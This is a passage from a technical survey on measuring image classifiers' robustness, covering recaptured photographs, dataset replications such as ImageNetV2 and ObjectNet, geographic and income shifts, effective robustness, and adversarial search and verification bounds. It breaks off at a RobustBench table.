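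| | Image that had 0.9 | Image that had 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| It now has 0.6 and the other has 0.2 | Still right, but no longer accepted | Right but not accepted before, now a confident error |
| It now has 0.2 and the other has 0.6 | Right and accepted before, now a confident error | No change |

Either way, there is one harmful flip and one retained right answer, so accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, and the system accepts one wrong answer on the altered images. The totals don't show whether that error replaced an answer the system had correctly accepted. This matters to an operator who used the clean results to decide which images were safe to automate.

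### What the answers show without the pairing

Suppose an evaluator has the predictions, confidences and true classes for all the clean and altered images, but no longer knows which altered image came from which clean one. Any clean prediction could then belong with any altered prediction in the same true class. Each way of pairing them gives a possible value for, say, the number of right answers that were no longer accepted after the alteration. The evaluator can conclude only that the true number lies between the lowest and highest of these values.

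In a class of ten images, a network might classify nine correctly when they are clean, eight of them with enough confidence to be accepted. After alteration it classifies eight correctly, but six of those fall below the confidence threshold. Only two clean predictions were not both correct and accepted, so at least four of the six images, and possibly all six, must have lost acceptance. If the evaluator also knows that the network classified the same eight images correctly before alteration, the minimum rises to five, because only one correct clean prediction was below the threshold.

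Wei and colleagues prove that knowing how many images in each class were classified correctly both times narrows the possible range of two quantities exactly as much as knowing all five counts. The first is the share of images that stay correctly classified but lose acceptance. The second is the average fall in the true class's probability among images classified correctly both times. The proof uses the fact that swapping right answers with one another doesn't change how the wrong answers are paired.

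The theorem doesn't extend to accepted right answers that become accepted errors. For these, separating persistent errors from changed errors can narrow the range further, because it limits which wrong answers could be harmful flips. The total number of accepted errors on the altered images can be counted without pairing the images.

These limits often leave a wide range. In one test, a classifier answered questions about 500 pictures and about photographs of printed copies of them. Based on the unpaired predictions alone, the share of answers that stayed right but were no longer accepted could be from 17.8% to 26.2%. Adding the counts of images it got right both times narrowed this to between 19.0% and 26.0%, and the true figure was 23.2%. Across all 11,088 combinations of classifier and condition, adding these counts narrowed the range by 14% to 31% on average, depending on the source of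 the images.

Unpaired predictions can still be enough to choose between two thresholds. For the same classifier, Wei and colleagues compared thresholds of about 0.67 and 0.72 on the altered images, using a penalty that gave equal weight to lost acceptances and to accepted right answers that became accepted errors. When the five counts for each class were also known, the possible penalties ranged from 14.9 to 18.4 points for the lower threshold and from 16.7 to 20.3 for the higher one. These ranges overlap, but the same pairing applies to both thresholds, and under every pairing that fits the counts, the lower threshold's penalty was at least 1.5 points smaller. Even without the counts, the lower threshold had the smaller penalty under every possible pairing.

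An evaluator running a new test can avoid this problem by saving an image identifier with each prediction, which takes almost no effort. The theorem is mainly useful for old results, and many published tables give only accuracies, from which we can establish less than from the full lists of predictions. Pairing each image with its altered version also makes the measured fall in accuracy more precise. With synthetic corruptions, pairing cut the standard error by about 40% compared with treating the two sets of answers as unrelated. Under the harshest camera conditions, the reduction was less than 10%, because the network got almost every altered image wrong regardless of its answer for the original.

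### Photographs of screens and prints

The corruptions in ImageNet-C alter a finished image file, but in use much of the damage happens earlier, from the lighting and the camera. To include such damage, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, created ImageNet-ES by displaying ImageNet pictures on a 55-inch television in a dark enclosure and photographing the screen with a Canon camera. The test set uses 1,000 originals, five from each of 200 classes. They photographed each original under 54 conditions, covering every combination of lamps on or off, three sensitivities (ISO), three shutter speeds and three apertures. They also took five shots in each light with automatic exposure.

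Unlike most objects, a television gives off its own light. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) printed the same 1,000 pictures on A4 plastic sheets and photographed the sheets under six kinds of lighting. The resulting collection, ImageNet-ES Diverse, has 162 conditions with manual settings. The table gives some of the accuracies in per cent.

| Network | Original files | Screen, all manual settings | Screen, automatic | Print, all manual settings | Print, automatic |
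|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0 | 50.4 | 32.1 | 12.0 | 17.6 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.1 | 66.3 | 62.0 | 21.4 | 33.6 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.9 | 77.6 | 79.0 | 29.3 | 45.5 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 79.8 | 84.3 | 35.3 | 62.8 |

The averages over manual settings do not represent ordinary photography well, because they include some combinations that nobody would choose, which let in so little or so much light that the picture loses its essential features. The automatic results are closer to ordinary use but still poor. ResNet-50 recognises fewer than one in five prints from pictures taken with the camera's automatic exposure, which is designed for human viewers.

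Part of that loss comes from the camera's settings. In the 2025 experiments, Baek and colleagues also took all 27 manual shots of each scene and kept the one on which the network was most confident. Compared with automatic exposure, this raised average accuracy across 12 networks from 59.8% to 85.6% on screens and from 34.2% to 59.8% on prints. The chosen shots were sometimes so dark or bright that people would struggle to make out the details. A recapture test therefore measures a network together with a camera and its settings, and changing the exposure rule could affect the result more than changing the network.

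Both collections also leave out much of what happens when a camera photographs an object. As Baek and colleagues acknowledged in 2024, a picture on a display can't reproduce how light falls on a solid object. Printed pictures avoid the screen's glow but are still flat.

### Choosing which images to photograph again

Photographing thousands of pictures takes far more work than running a corruption program, so it would help to know in advance which pictures networks are likely to misclassify. Wei and colleagues tested whether a network's answers on synthetic corruptions could predict these failures. They used 44 classifiers, ranging from AlexNet to networks with billions of parameters, and the 1,000 original images behind the two collections. They set up the test with half of the images and evaluated it on the other half.

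They applied nine corruptions to each original, including fog, motion blur and JPEG compression, at severities 2 and 4. For every image that a classifier got right when clean, the risk score is the average probability that it gave the true class $y$ over the 18 corrupted versions:

$$U = \frac{1}{18}\sum_{c=1}^{18} p_y(x'_c)$$

A low $U$ means high risk. Suppose a classifier is 95% confident on clean image A but averages 50% on its corrupted versions, while for image B it starts at 85% and averages 80%. We would photograph B first if we ranked the images by clean confidence, but A first if we ranked them by $U$.

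Wei and colleagues then took the 20% of images with the highest risk and counted what share of all the failures under recapture were among them. These are the averages for mild conditions, meaning those in which the 44 classifiers had a mean accuracy of at least 40% on the set-up images:

| How the images were ranked | Failures found, screens | Failures found, prints |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 18 corruptions ($U$) | 67% | 45% |
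| Average over 18 small shifts, rotations, zooms and similar changes | 60% | 37% |
| Confidence on the clean image | 58% | 36% |
| At random | 20% | 20% |
| Perfect ranking | 88% | 64% |

In many conditions more than 20% of the images fail, so even a perfect ranking misses some failures. This explains much of the gap between screens and prints. On average, 17% of the images failed under mild screen recapture and 36% under mild print recapture, so catching 45% of the print failures is a better result than it looks.

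The gain over clean confidence is modest but appears for all 44 classifiers, on both screens and prints. It also depends on the individual image, not just its class. When Wei and colleagues gave each image the score of another image of the same class, the ranking became barely better than chance. The probability that a failing image ranked as riskier than a surviving one dropped from about 0.85 to 0.55 on screens and from 0.80 to 0.58 on prints.

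An evaluator may not need all eighteen corruptions. Six chosen at random kept an average of 81% of the gain on screens and 92% on prints. A single corruption was less dependable, and on screens the worst one did slightly worse than clean confidence.

It is less clear why corruptions do better than small shifts and rotations. The corruptions were also stronger. The classifiers got 13.7% of the severity 4 images and 6.5% of the severity 2 images wrong, but only 2.0% of the shifted and rotated ones. Stronger rotations might have worked just as well. Wei and colleagues therefore claim an advantage only for the set of corruptions they tested.

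The method helps little when conditions are bad. The mild conditions include 44 of the 54 screen conditions but only 51 of the 162 print conditions. In the 86 print conditions where mean accuracy was below 20%, about 96% of the images failed. Testing the 20% of images ranked riskiest found 20.4% of the failures there, and choosing images by clean confidence found 20.3%, both close to the 20% expected from picking at random.

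These results all come from one pool of images, one set of classifiers and one camera set-up. Wei and colleagues first explored the ranking on the evaluation images, which could have made it look better than it is, but the gain was about the same when they swapped the two halves. We can't tell from that check whether the ranking would work with another camera or with solid objects.

### Whether the labels still apply

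A harmful flip counts against a network only if the original label is right and the altered picture still shows the object. Wei and colleagues checked the labels against ReaL, a later set of annotations that lists every acceptable answer for an image. ReaL has at least one acceptable answer for 473 of the 500 evaluation images, but for 49 of those 473, its answers don't include the original label.

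| Outcome, averaged over all conditions | Screens, original labels | Screens, ReaL | Prints, original labels | Prints, ReaL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful flip | 24.2% | 22.0% | 64.0% | 59.7% |
| Correction | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Persistent error | 4.0% | 8.0% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| Changed error | 5.0% | 6.6% | 8.7% | 12.6% |
| Retained correctness | 65.3% | 62.0% | 25.5% | 24.4% |

Harmful flips are far more common than corrections with either set of labels, so the fall in accuracy only slightly understates the share of harmful flips in these tests. The share of persistent errors is much less certain because it roughly doubles when the labels change.

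ReaL labels describe the original files, however, so they can't show whether a person would still recognise the object in a dark or washed-out photograph of a print. Wei and colleagues planned to have two reviewers judge 200 persistent errors, but had no ratings when they released the paper. Until someone does this kind of check, we won't know whether some of the failures in the harsher conditions involve pictures that nobody could classify.

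### Predicting the accuracy of a whole model

Wei and colleagues also tested whether synthetic results could predict a model's accuracy on the recaptured images. They sorted the 44 classifiers into ten groups, mostly by training method or data, and predicted each group's accuracy from the other nine. For mild conditions, predictions from clean accuracy alone were off by an average of 4.9 percentage points on screens and 6.6 on prints. Adding ordinary summaries of the synthetic results, such as accuracy and mean confidence on corrupted images, cut the errors to 2.7 and 3.0 points.

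Summaries that depend on the pairing, such as the label-change rate, helped less reliably. Adding them to a fuller set of unpaired summaries reduced the error on prints from 3.4 to 2.3 points but raised it on screens from 2.9 to 3.0. Pairing is therefore more useful for choosing images than for ranking models, for which the usual accuracy scores are already mostly sufficient.

Predictions of this kind could fail for a network trained to withstand synthetic damage. In their 2024 experiments, Baek and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with cropping and flipping alone, and again with AugMix, DeepAugment and some simpler colour changes added. The additions raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.0% to 57.4%, but its accuracy on photographs of screens went from 49.6% to 49.1%. Replacing half of the training pictures with photographs of screens, without the additions, raised accuracy on such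 photographs to 55.8% but accuracy on ImageNet-C only to 51.8%. This fits Mintun and colleagues' finding that augmentation helps most against damage that resembles it.

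## New photographs of the same objects and scenes

Photographing a printed picture changes the lighting and the camera, but not the object, its pose or its background. To vary those, evaluators have to collect new pictures of the same classes. A new photograph of a teapot doesn't correspond to any particular old one, so evaluators can only compare the overall accuracy on each set. The two accuracies may differ simply because the new pictures are harder to classify.

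### Collecting ImageNet a second time

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the procedure that had produced ImageNet's validation images. They searched the photo site Flickr for pictures uploaded in about the same period and showed them, in grids of 48, to paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who marked every picture that contained a named object. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who marked it is its selection frequency. The grids also included some original validation images, so that Recht and colleagues could estimate selection frequencies for those too. For each class they then drew ten new pictures with about the same spread of selection frequencies as the original images, and they removed mislabelled pictures by hand. The resulting test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images.

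Accuracy on it was 11 to 14 percentage points lower for the networks they tested. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, ResNet-152 from 78.3% to 67.0% and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. To look for the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference in error rate $L$ into three parts. Here $S$ and $S'$ are the old and new test sets, and $D$ and $D'$ are the populations of pictures they come from:

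$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

The last part is the luck of the draw, which for 10,000 pictures is at most about one point either way. The first arises if developers have tuned their networks to the old test images over the years. Later networks have had more of this tuning, so they should lose more on new images, but they lost slightly less. Across all the networks, the new accuracy was close to

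$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

with both accuracies in per cent, so each point gained on the old images brought 1.11 points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues admit that tuning could still have cost every network the same amount. They think the middle part, a difference between the two populations, is the more likely cause.

Two other test sets that they drew from the same Flickr pictures support this. Each used a different rule for choosing among correctly labelled images:

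| Rule for choosing the ten pictures per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original images | 73% | −11.8 |
| At least 70% of workers selected the picture | 85% | −3.2 |
| The pictures selected most often | 93% | +2.1 |

Accuracy varied by about 14 points depending on how the evaluators picked images from the same pool. The first row is puzzling because workers selected the original images only 71% of the time. If selection frequency measures how easy an image is, the matched set should have been no harder than the original.

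### Why matched pictures were not equally easy

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often people in general would select a picture. An unfiltered pool from Flickr contains many doubtful pictures, some of which score high by luck.

Suppose, using invented figures, that workers select clear pictures 90% of the time and doubtful ones 50% of the time, and that 90% of the original images are clear but only 30% of the Flickr pool. The chance that exactly eight of ten workers select a picture is then 19.4% if it is clear and 4.4% if it is doubtful. Among the pictures with eight votes, about 98% of the originals would be clear, compared with 65% of the Flickr pictures, so matching the two groups by votes would leave the new set harder. In a simplified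 model, Engstrom and colleagues show that asking more workers reduces this bias but no finite number removes it.

They then asked 40 workers about each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, although ImageNetV2's had earlier appeared higher. Reweighting ImageNetV2 to match the new frequencies reduced the average accuracy drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Frequencies based on 40 votes are still noisy, and correcting for the remaining noise with a statistical model reduced the drop to 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

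Networks still score about 12 points lower on ImageNetV2, but Engstrom and colleagues attribute about two thirds of that drop to pictures that people also select less readily. However, a picture that crowd workers select less often when scanning a grid is not necessarily harder to classify. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, cite an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. If that is right, some of the pictures that Engstrom and colleagues count as harder are much harder for networks than for an attentive person.

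### Objects photographed to order

People post photographs on Flickr that they want to share, so chairs there tend to appear upright, from the front and in a tidy room. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, avoided this by paying people to photograph objects in their own homes. An app named an object without showing an example, and chose one of four kinds of room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations. An animated box showed the pose. The workers sent in 95,824 photographs, of which 50,000 remained after checks. These cover 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. Nearly a quarter of the submissions were photographs of screens, from workers who didn't own the object. Barbu and colleagues removed these because they were very easy for networks to classify.

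On the 113 classes that the new photographs share with ImageNet, six networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on the new photographs than on ImageNet's. ResNet-152 got 29% of the new ones right. Seven people named the objects in the scenes correctly about 95% of the time, so bad photographs probably don't explain most of the drop.

Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the three things they controlled, which were room, camera angle and rotation. ResNet-152's accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 15 between the best and worst camera angles and 20 between the best and worst rotations. These gaps are weaker evidence than they seem, because Barbu and colleagues ranked the settings separately within each class before averaging. Each class has about 160 photographs, or about 40 per room, so chance alone would often separate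 the best and worst of the four rooms by more than ten points. The same problem affects their finding that accuracy nearly returns to ImageNet levels on the better settings alone.

Their training experiment is more convincing. They retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on a few ObjectNet pictures per class, although they forbid anyone else to train on ObjectNet. Eight pictures per class raised its accuracy from 29% to 39%, and 64 raised it to 50%. On 11 other collections, eight pictures per class had raised accuracy by an average of about 37 points, so unfamiliarity with the style of the pictures does not fully explain the network's low accuracy on ObjectNet.

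Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, objected that ObjectNet tests whether a network can pick out the intended object as well as recognize it. Most ImageNet pictures show a single object, but a photograph of a banana on a kitchen counter also shows the counter and anything else on it, and a network that names one of those is marked wrong. Borji drew a box around the named object in all 18,574 pictures of the shared classes and gave the networks only the contents of the box. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than in the original ObjectNet paper and 20 to 30 points higher than Borji's own results on whole pictures. For bananas it rose from 27% to 70%, but overall accuracy was still far below that on ImageNet.

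### Accuracy beyond what the old test predicts

As in tests on damaged images, accuracy on new pictures partly reflects how good a network is in general, and a small drop may only mean that it was poor to begin with. Taori and colleagues therefore measure each network against what its old accuracy would predict. If $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the old test set, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the new one, and $\beta$ is a curve fitted to ordinary networks, the effective robustness of a network $f$ is

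$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

An ordinary network scores about zero. The difficulty of the new pictures lowers both the curve and the network's own score, so it mostly cancels out.

OpenAI trained CLIP, for example, on 400 million captioned web images. CLIP can classify a picture without training on ImageNet. It chooses the class name that best fits the picture. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports CLIP's accuracy on both test sets, before and after further training on ImageNet ("fine-tuning"). The last two columns below use the straight line that Recht and colleagues fitted.

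| Network | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Predicted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no ImageNet training | 68.35 | 61.90 | 55.7 | +6.2 |
| CLIP, ordinary fine-tuning | 81.30 | 70.60 | 70.0 | +0.6 |
| CLIP, WiSE-FT | 82.50 | 73.10 | 71.4 | +1.7 |

For the first row, the prediction is 1.11 × 68.35 − 20.2 = 55.7, and CLIP scores 6.2 points higher. Fine-tuning makes CLIP 8.7 points more accurate on the new pictures but removes nearly all of its effective robustness. WiSE-FT, which averages the network's weights from before and after fine-tuning, keeps a little more effective robustness than fine-tuning alone.

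A developer who only wanted accuracy on pictures like those in ImageNetV2 would choose a fine-tuned version of CLIP, but the original might be better for less similar pictures. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered CLIP's accuracy from 77.6% to 65.6% on ImageNet-R, a set of artworks and other renditions of objects, and from 50.1% to 36.6% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an older network had misclassified.

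Effective robustness can also rise while $\mathrm{acc}_2$ falls, so Taori and colleagues report relative robustness as well, which is the change in $\mathrm{acc}_2$ that a training method brings. On a test that uses the worst of several neighbouring video frames, networks trained on adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. The ResNet-50s among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, which means that on average they were less accurate on this test than the ordinary network.

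Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks in this way. How well a network handled artificial damage, including the kinds in ImageNet-C, was at best a weak predictor of its effective robustness on new photographs. Training on larger and more varied collections was the only approach that helped on several of the new test sets, and it did not always help. A network trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5 points, but one trained on 300 million pictures from Google lost 0.2.

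### Why the points fall on a line

The method depends on a model's accuracy on the old pictures predicting its accuracy on the new ones well. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, checked this with more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. For ImageNetV2, a straight line relating the two accuracies accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models. A straight line also fitted almost as well for satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, its training time or the number of training pictures usually moved it along the line.

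The lines are straightest on a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Recht and colleagues had suggested a simple model that would produce such a line. Give every network a skill $s$ and every picture a difficulty, and let the chance of a right answer be $\Phi$ of skill minus difficulty. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the network's accuracy is

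$$a = \Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

On the probit scale, this is a linear function of $s$ for any test set, so the accuracies on two test sets are also linear functions of each other. If $\sigma = 1$ for both sets and the mean difficulty rises from 0 to 0.5, the accuracy of a network with a skill of 1.5 falls from 86% to 76%, and that of a network with a skill of 0.5 falls from 64% to 50%. The weaker network loses more percentage points even though the difficulty rises equally for both, which may partly explain why the slope for ImageNetV2 is above one. Recht and colleagues present the model as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

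Predicting a network's accuracy on new pictures from its accuracy on familiar ones assumes that the same pictures are hard for all networks, and sometimes they aren't. Miller and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in images of tissue samples and tested them on images from another hospital, which stained and scanned its slides differently. Networks that were 95% accurate on images from the familiar hospitals were between about 50% (chance) and 95% accurate on those from the new one. The relation between the two accuracies also broke down for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10. On photographs from wildlife cameras, networks first trained on ImageNet showed a different linear relation from those trained on wildlife pictures alone.

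Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data combined with features irrelevant to the right answer can be enough to make networks with higher accuracy on familiar data less accurate on new data. When this happens, $\beta$ slopes downwards, and a positive score means only that a network did better than a prediction that falls as accuracy on familiar data rises.

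Label errors can change the sign of effective robustness. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) fitted a line to 67 classifiers on ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult images, about half of them from ImageNet. For 22 models that match images to text, like CLIP, and were not trained on ImageNet, effective robustness averaged −3.7 points with the original labels and +2.1 with corrected ones. On the ImageNet half, where people had corrected the labels, it rose from −12.5 to −8.4. We can therefore be more confident that the corrections raised effective robustness than that its average is positive.

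### Labels for scenes

An evaluator can usually settle whether a picture contains a teapot by pointing to it, but a scene label such as "kitchen" or "market" applies to the whole picture and depends partly on what people do there. A room with a stove, a dining table and a sofa could be a kitchen, a dining room or a living room, and a street with stalls could be a market or just a street. Borji's remedy of cropping to the object doesn't work for scenes because there is no single object to crop to. Randomising the background, as in ObjectNet, would remove much of the evidence for the label.

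Places-205 is a large collection of scene photographs sorted into 205 such categories. Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker (2023), in *GeoNet*, used it to test whether scene classifiers work in other parts of the world. They looked up where the Flickr pictures in Places were taken and found about 190,000 from the United States but only 27,000 from Asia. They kept the Asian pictures for testing and collected another 187,000 for training by searching Flickr for the category names in English and six other languages. A ResNet-50, already trained on ImageNet, then learned the categories from one region's pictures. These are its accuracies in per cent:

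| Scene pictures used for training | Tested on the United States | Tested on Asia |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 56.35 | 36.27 |
| Asia | 21.03 | 49.63 |

Even on American pictures, the American network's best guess is right only slightly more than half the time. The correct label is among its five best guesses for 85% of these pictures, which is consistent with the problem of overlapping categories. Kalluri and colleagues give train station and subway station as an example.

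The two test sets behind the fall from 56% to 36% may not be equally hard. The Asian column compares both networks on the same pictures, and there the network trained in Asia is 13 points more accurate than the one trained in the United States. This gap may understate the benefit of local training, because the labels of the Asian training pictures come from users' tags and contain more errors. Those errors may also explain part of the much larger gap in the American column.

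To describe what changes between regions, Kalluri and colleagues divide a picture into its foreground $f$ and background $b$. With $y$ for the class, they write the probability of meeting a given picture and label as

$$P(x,y) = P(b \mid y)\,P(f \mid y)\,P(y)$$

A change in the first factor is a context shift, as when markets have different surroundings. A change in the second is a design shift, as when castles are built in another style. A change in the third is a prior shift. For example, monasteries are more common in the Asian pictures and baseball stadiums in the American ones. The formula assumes that foreground and background are independent once the class is known, which is doubtful for rooms, where the furniture tends to match the walls and floor.

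Prior shift is the only one of the three that they could remove. When they dropped the categories with too few pictures, about a quarter of the total, and gave the rest about the same number each, the American network's loss on Asian scenes shrank from 20.1 to 12.9 points. Some of that change may come from dropping the categories. The remaining loss presumably comes from how the places look. In one example, the network focused on the background of an Asian kitchen and classified the kitchen as an art studio.

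The same problem appears on a companion test with 600 object classes, where a network trained on American pictures classified 37% of the Asian pictures correctly and one trained on Asian pictures classified 60% correctly. The loss in accuracy was smallest for food, such as bottled water and ice cream, which looks much the same in both places, and large for equipment such as brooms and sewing machines.

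Kalluri and colleagues also tried eight methods that adapt a network to a new region using unlabelled pictures from it. The best of them reached 34.7% accuracy on Asian scenes, slightly less than the network without adaptation. "Asia" is a very broad category. Flickr's users are also mostly American, so some of the Asian pictures may show what visitors chose to photograph.

### Household income

Differences between countries are partly differences in wealth. Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of everyday things in homes around the world, labeled with each household's income. According to *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025), these monthly incomes range from about $27 to $19,671, adjusted for local prices.

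*STAMP* (2026), which proposes a way to predict a network's accuracy on new data, used 1,600 Dollar Street pictures from four regions. Accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on these pictures well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Better network designs raised accuracy for all income groups, but by more percentage points for richer homes, so progress on ImageNet was not closing the gap between richer and poorer homes. Incomes in this set run only from $210 to $1,841 a month, which leaves out the poorest and richest homes, where the gap could well be larger.

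Dollar Street labels objects by their function, which complicates the comparison. One picture labelled "bed" shows a straw mat. A network that classifies it as "mat" has recognised the object but is marked wrong, and this will happen more often in homes that use something other than the standard product. *Culture Affordance Atlas* adds a second label to each picture giving the object's ordinary name, which would let an evaluator separate these cases from real recognition failures. Income and country are also hard to separate without comparing households with similar incomes in different countries.

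### Training on the web

Networks trained on web pictures have seen far more homes, streets and camera angles than ImageNet contains, and this has narrowed some of the gaps in accuracy. Recht and colleagues' line predicts that an ordinary network with CLIP's ImageNet accuracy would lose 12.7 points on ImageNetV2, but CLIP loses only 6.5. Part of CLIP's loss must come from the harder pictures that Engstrom and colleagues identified.

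The geographic gap has been harder to close. Kalluri and colleagues took large networks pretrained on 400 million captioned pictures or 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, fine-tuned them on American scenes and tested them on Asian ones. All were less accurate than the same networks fine-tuned on Asian scenes. Fine-tuning on American scenes may have removed some of what the networks had learned about Asian ones, just as fine-tuning removed most of CLIP's advantage on ImageNetV2, so the result doesn't show that web training failed to teach them what Asian scenes look like.

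General-purpose models still have trouble with photographs that don't show the object clearly. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) tested four of them on product photographs taken by blind and low-vision people. On good pictures, even the weaker two, Llama and Molmo, named about 86% of the products correctly. On poor ones, the best model, from OpenAI's GPT series, named only 74.9%. Nearly 60% of the poor pictures had more than one fault, and accuracy fell sharply as the number of faults increased. A benchmark that applies one corruption at a time would not measure this effect.

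Recent tests on places mostly measure whether models can identify where a picture was taken, not what kind of scene it shows. *TimeSpot* (2026) compared models across Asian countries and found that accuracy was generally higher and steadier for urban and coastal countries than for inland or mountainous ones such as Nepal and Mongolia. Within a single country, accuracy could range from near zero for one model to perfect for another. *AcrossPlace* (2026) had models match written descriptions to pictures of places. The models did much worse when the pictures used to write the descriptions were replaced with independent photographs of the same places. Both results suggest that broad training has not made models equally reliable everywhere, but a model that fails to locate a market in Nepal could still recognise it as a market.

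Networks trained on pictures from the web may also have been trained on some of the test pictures. ImageNetV2 and Places draw on Flickr, so a collection of billions of web pictures may include some that are also in those datasets. This overlap can't be detected from effective robustness. Memorising ImageNetV2 pictures would make a network's effective robustness too high, while memorising ImageNet's validation pictures would inflate its predicted accuracy and so make its effective robustness too low.

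Barbu and colleagues anticipated that ObjectNet pictures might end up in training collections, because researchers had already found pictures shared between ImageNet and a popular collection of bird photographs. They put a one-pixel red border around every ObjectNet picture, which evaluators remove just before testing. Anyone with access to a training collection can search it for pictures with the border, but outsiders can't search a collection that its developer keeps private.

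Even an open collection's coverage of the world is hard to measure. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) tried programs that estimate a picture's location, found that they often got the country wrong, and relied on place names in the captions instead. This method can't count pictures whose captions name no place, so nobody can easily check whether a model that does badly on pictures from Nepal was trained on few of them.

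## The worst change and the typical change near one image

The test sets described so far contain changes and photographs chosen in advance. An evaluator can instead start from a single image and measure the worst case, by looking for the smallest change that makes the network err, or the typical case, by counting how often the network errs under random changes. A network can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

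### The distance to the nearest error

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, define the pointwise robustness of a network $f$ at an image $x$ as the distance to the nearest image with a different label:

$$\rho(f,x) = \inf\{\,\|x'-x\|_\infty : f(x') \neq f(x)\,\}$$

If the network classifies $x$ correctly and the change is too small to alter what the picture shows, this is the distance to the nearest misclassified image. If the network already misclassifies $x$, the measure counts keeping the wrong label as robustness.

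Bastani and colleagues measure distance as the largest change to any pixel value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and ignore errors further away than a limit $\epsilon$, which they set at 20. They summarise a test set with two statistics:

$$\phi = P[\rho(f,x) \le \epsilon] \qquad\qquad \mu = E[\rho(f,x) \mid \rho(f,x) \le \epsilon]$$

The adversarial frequency $\phi$ is the share of images whose label changes somewhere within the limit. The adversarial severity $\mu$ is the average distance from those images to the nearest label change, so a lower number is worse.

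Suppose the distances for four images are 4, 10, 18 and 30, which gives a frequency of 75% and a severity of 10.7. If more training moves the third image's nearest error from 18 to 25, the frequency falls to 50% and the severity to 7. The lower severity looks worse, although no image has become easier to misclassify. Bastani and colleagues treat frequency as the more important number and use severity to separate networks with similar frequencies.

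### Training against one search

Nobody can check every image near $x$, so evaluators rely on programs that search for errors. Bastani and colleagues wrote one that searches only the region around an image where the network behaves as a linear function, which makes the search fast. They compared it with an older search on a network that classifies images from MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. They also trained the network further, for two rounds, on the adversarial examples each search found. The figures are percentages.

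| Network | Clean accuracy | Frequency, older search | Frequency, new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.08 | 1.32 | 7.15 |
| Trained against the older search | 99.15 | 0.99 | 6.97 |
| Trained against the new search | 99.23 | 1.12 | 5.03 |

Training the network against the older search removed a quarter of the vulnerable images, as measured by that same search. But the new search found 697 vulnerable images among the 10,000 test images after this training, compared with 715 before, so the network had mostly learned to withstand the particular examples that the older search finds. Training against the new search improved the results by 30% as measured by the new search and 15% as measured by the older one. A third search might have shown a smaller improvement.

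For CIFAR-10, Bastani and colleagues used a larger network and only their own search. Training lowered the frequency from 61.5% to 59.6% and raised the average distance from 2.8 to 3.9, while clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Without a second search, there is no way to tell whether this small gain was specific to theirs.

### Searches and proofs

Bastani and colleagues tried a third, very fast search on the original MNIST network. It found only one vulnerable image, while the other two searches found 132 and 715. An evaluator who had used only the fast search would have thought the network almost perfectly robust.

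A search can miss closer errors, so it gives only an upper bound on pointwise robustness, while a proof gives a lower bound. Across a whole test set, accuracy under attack is likewise an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, and the share of images with a proof is a lower bound.

The public leaderboard RobustBench gives both bounds for one CIFAR-10 network when each pixel value can change by up to 8 steps out of 255. The network classifies 32.64% of the test images correctly under attack, and for 32.24% there is a proof that no such change makes it wrong, so only about 40 of the 10,000 images are in doubt. But it classifies only 44.73% of the unaltered images correctly. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) note in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* that training a network so that proofs succeed typically lowers its accuracy a lot.

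### RobustBench

RobustBench ranks networks by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has left them with. Its standard test is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, some using the network's internal calculations and others only its outputs. If another attack lowers a network's accuracy further, that result decides its rank. These are some of the 99 entries for CIFAR-10 at the same limit of 8 steps, in per cent:

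| Entry | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Lowest accuracy under any known attack |
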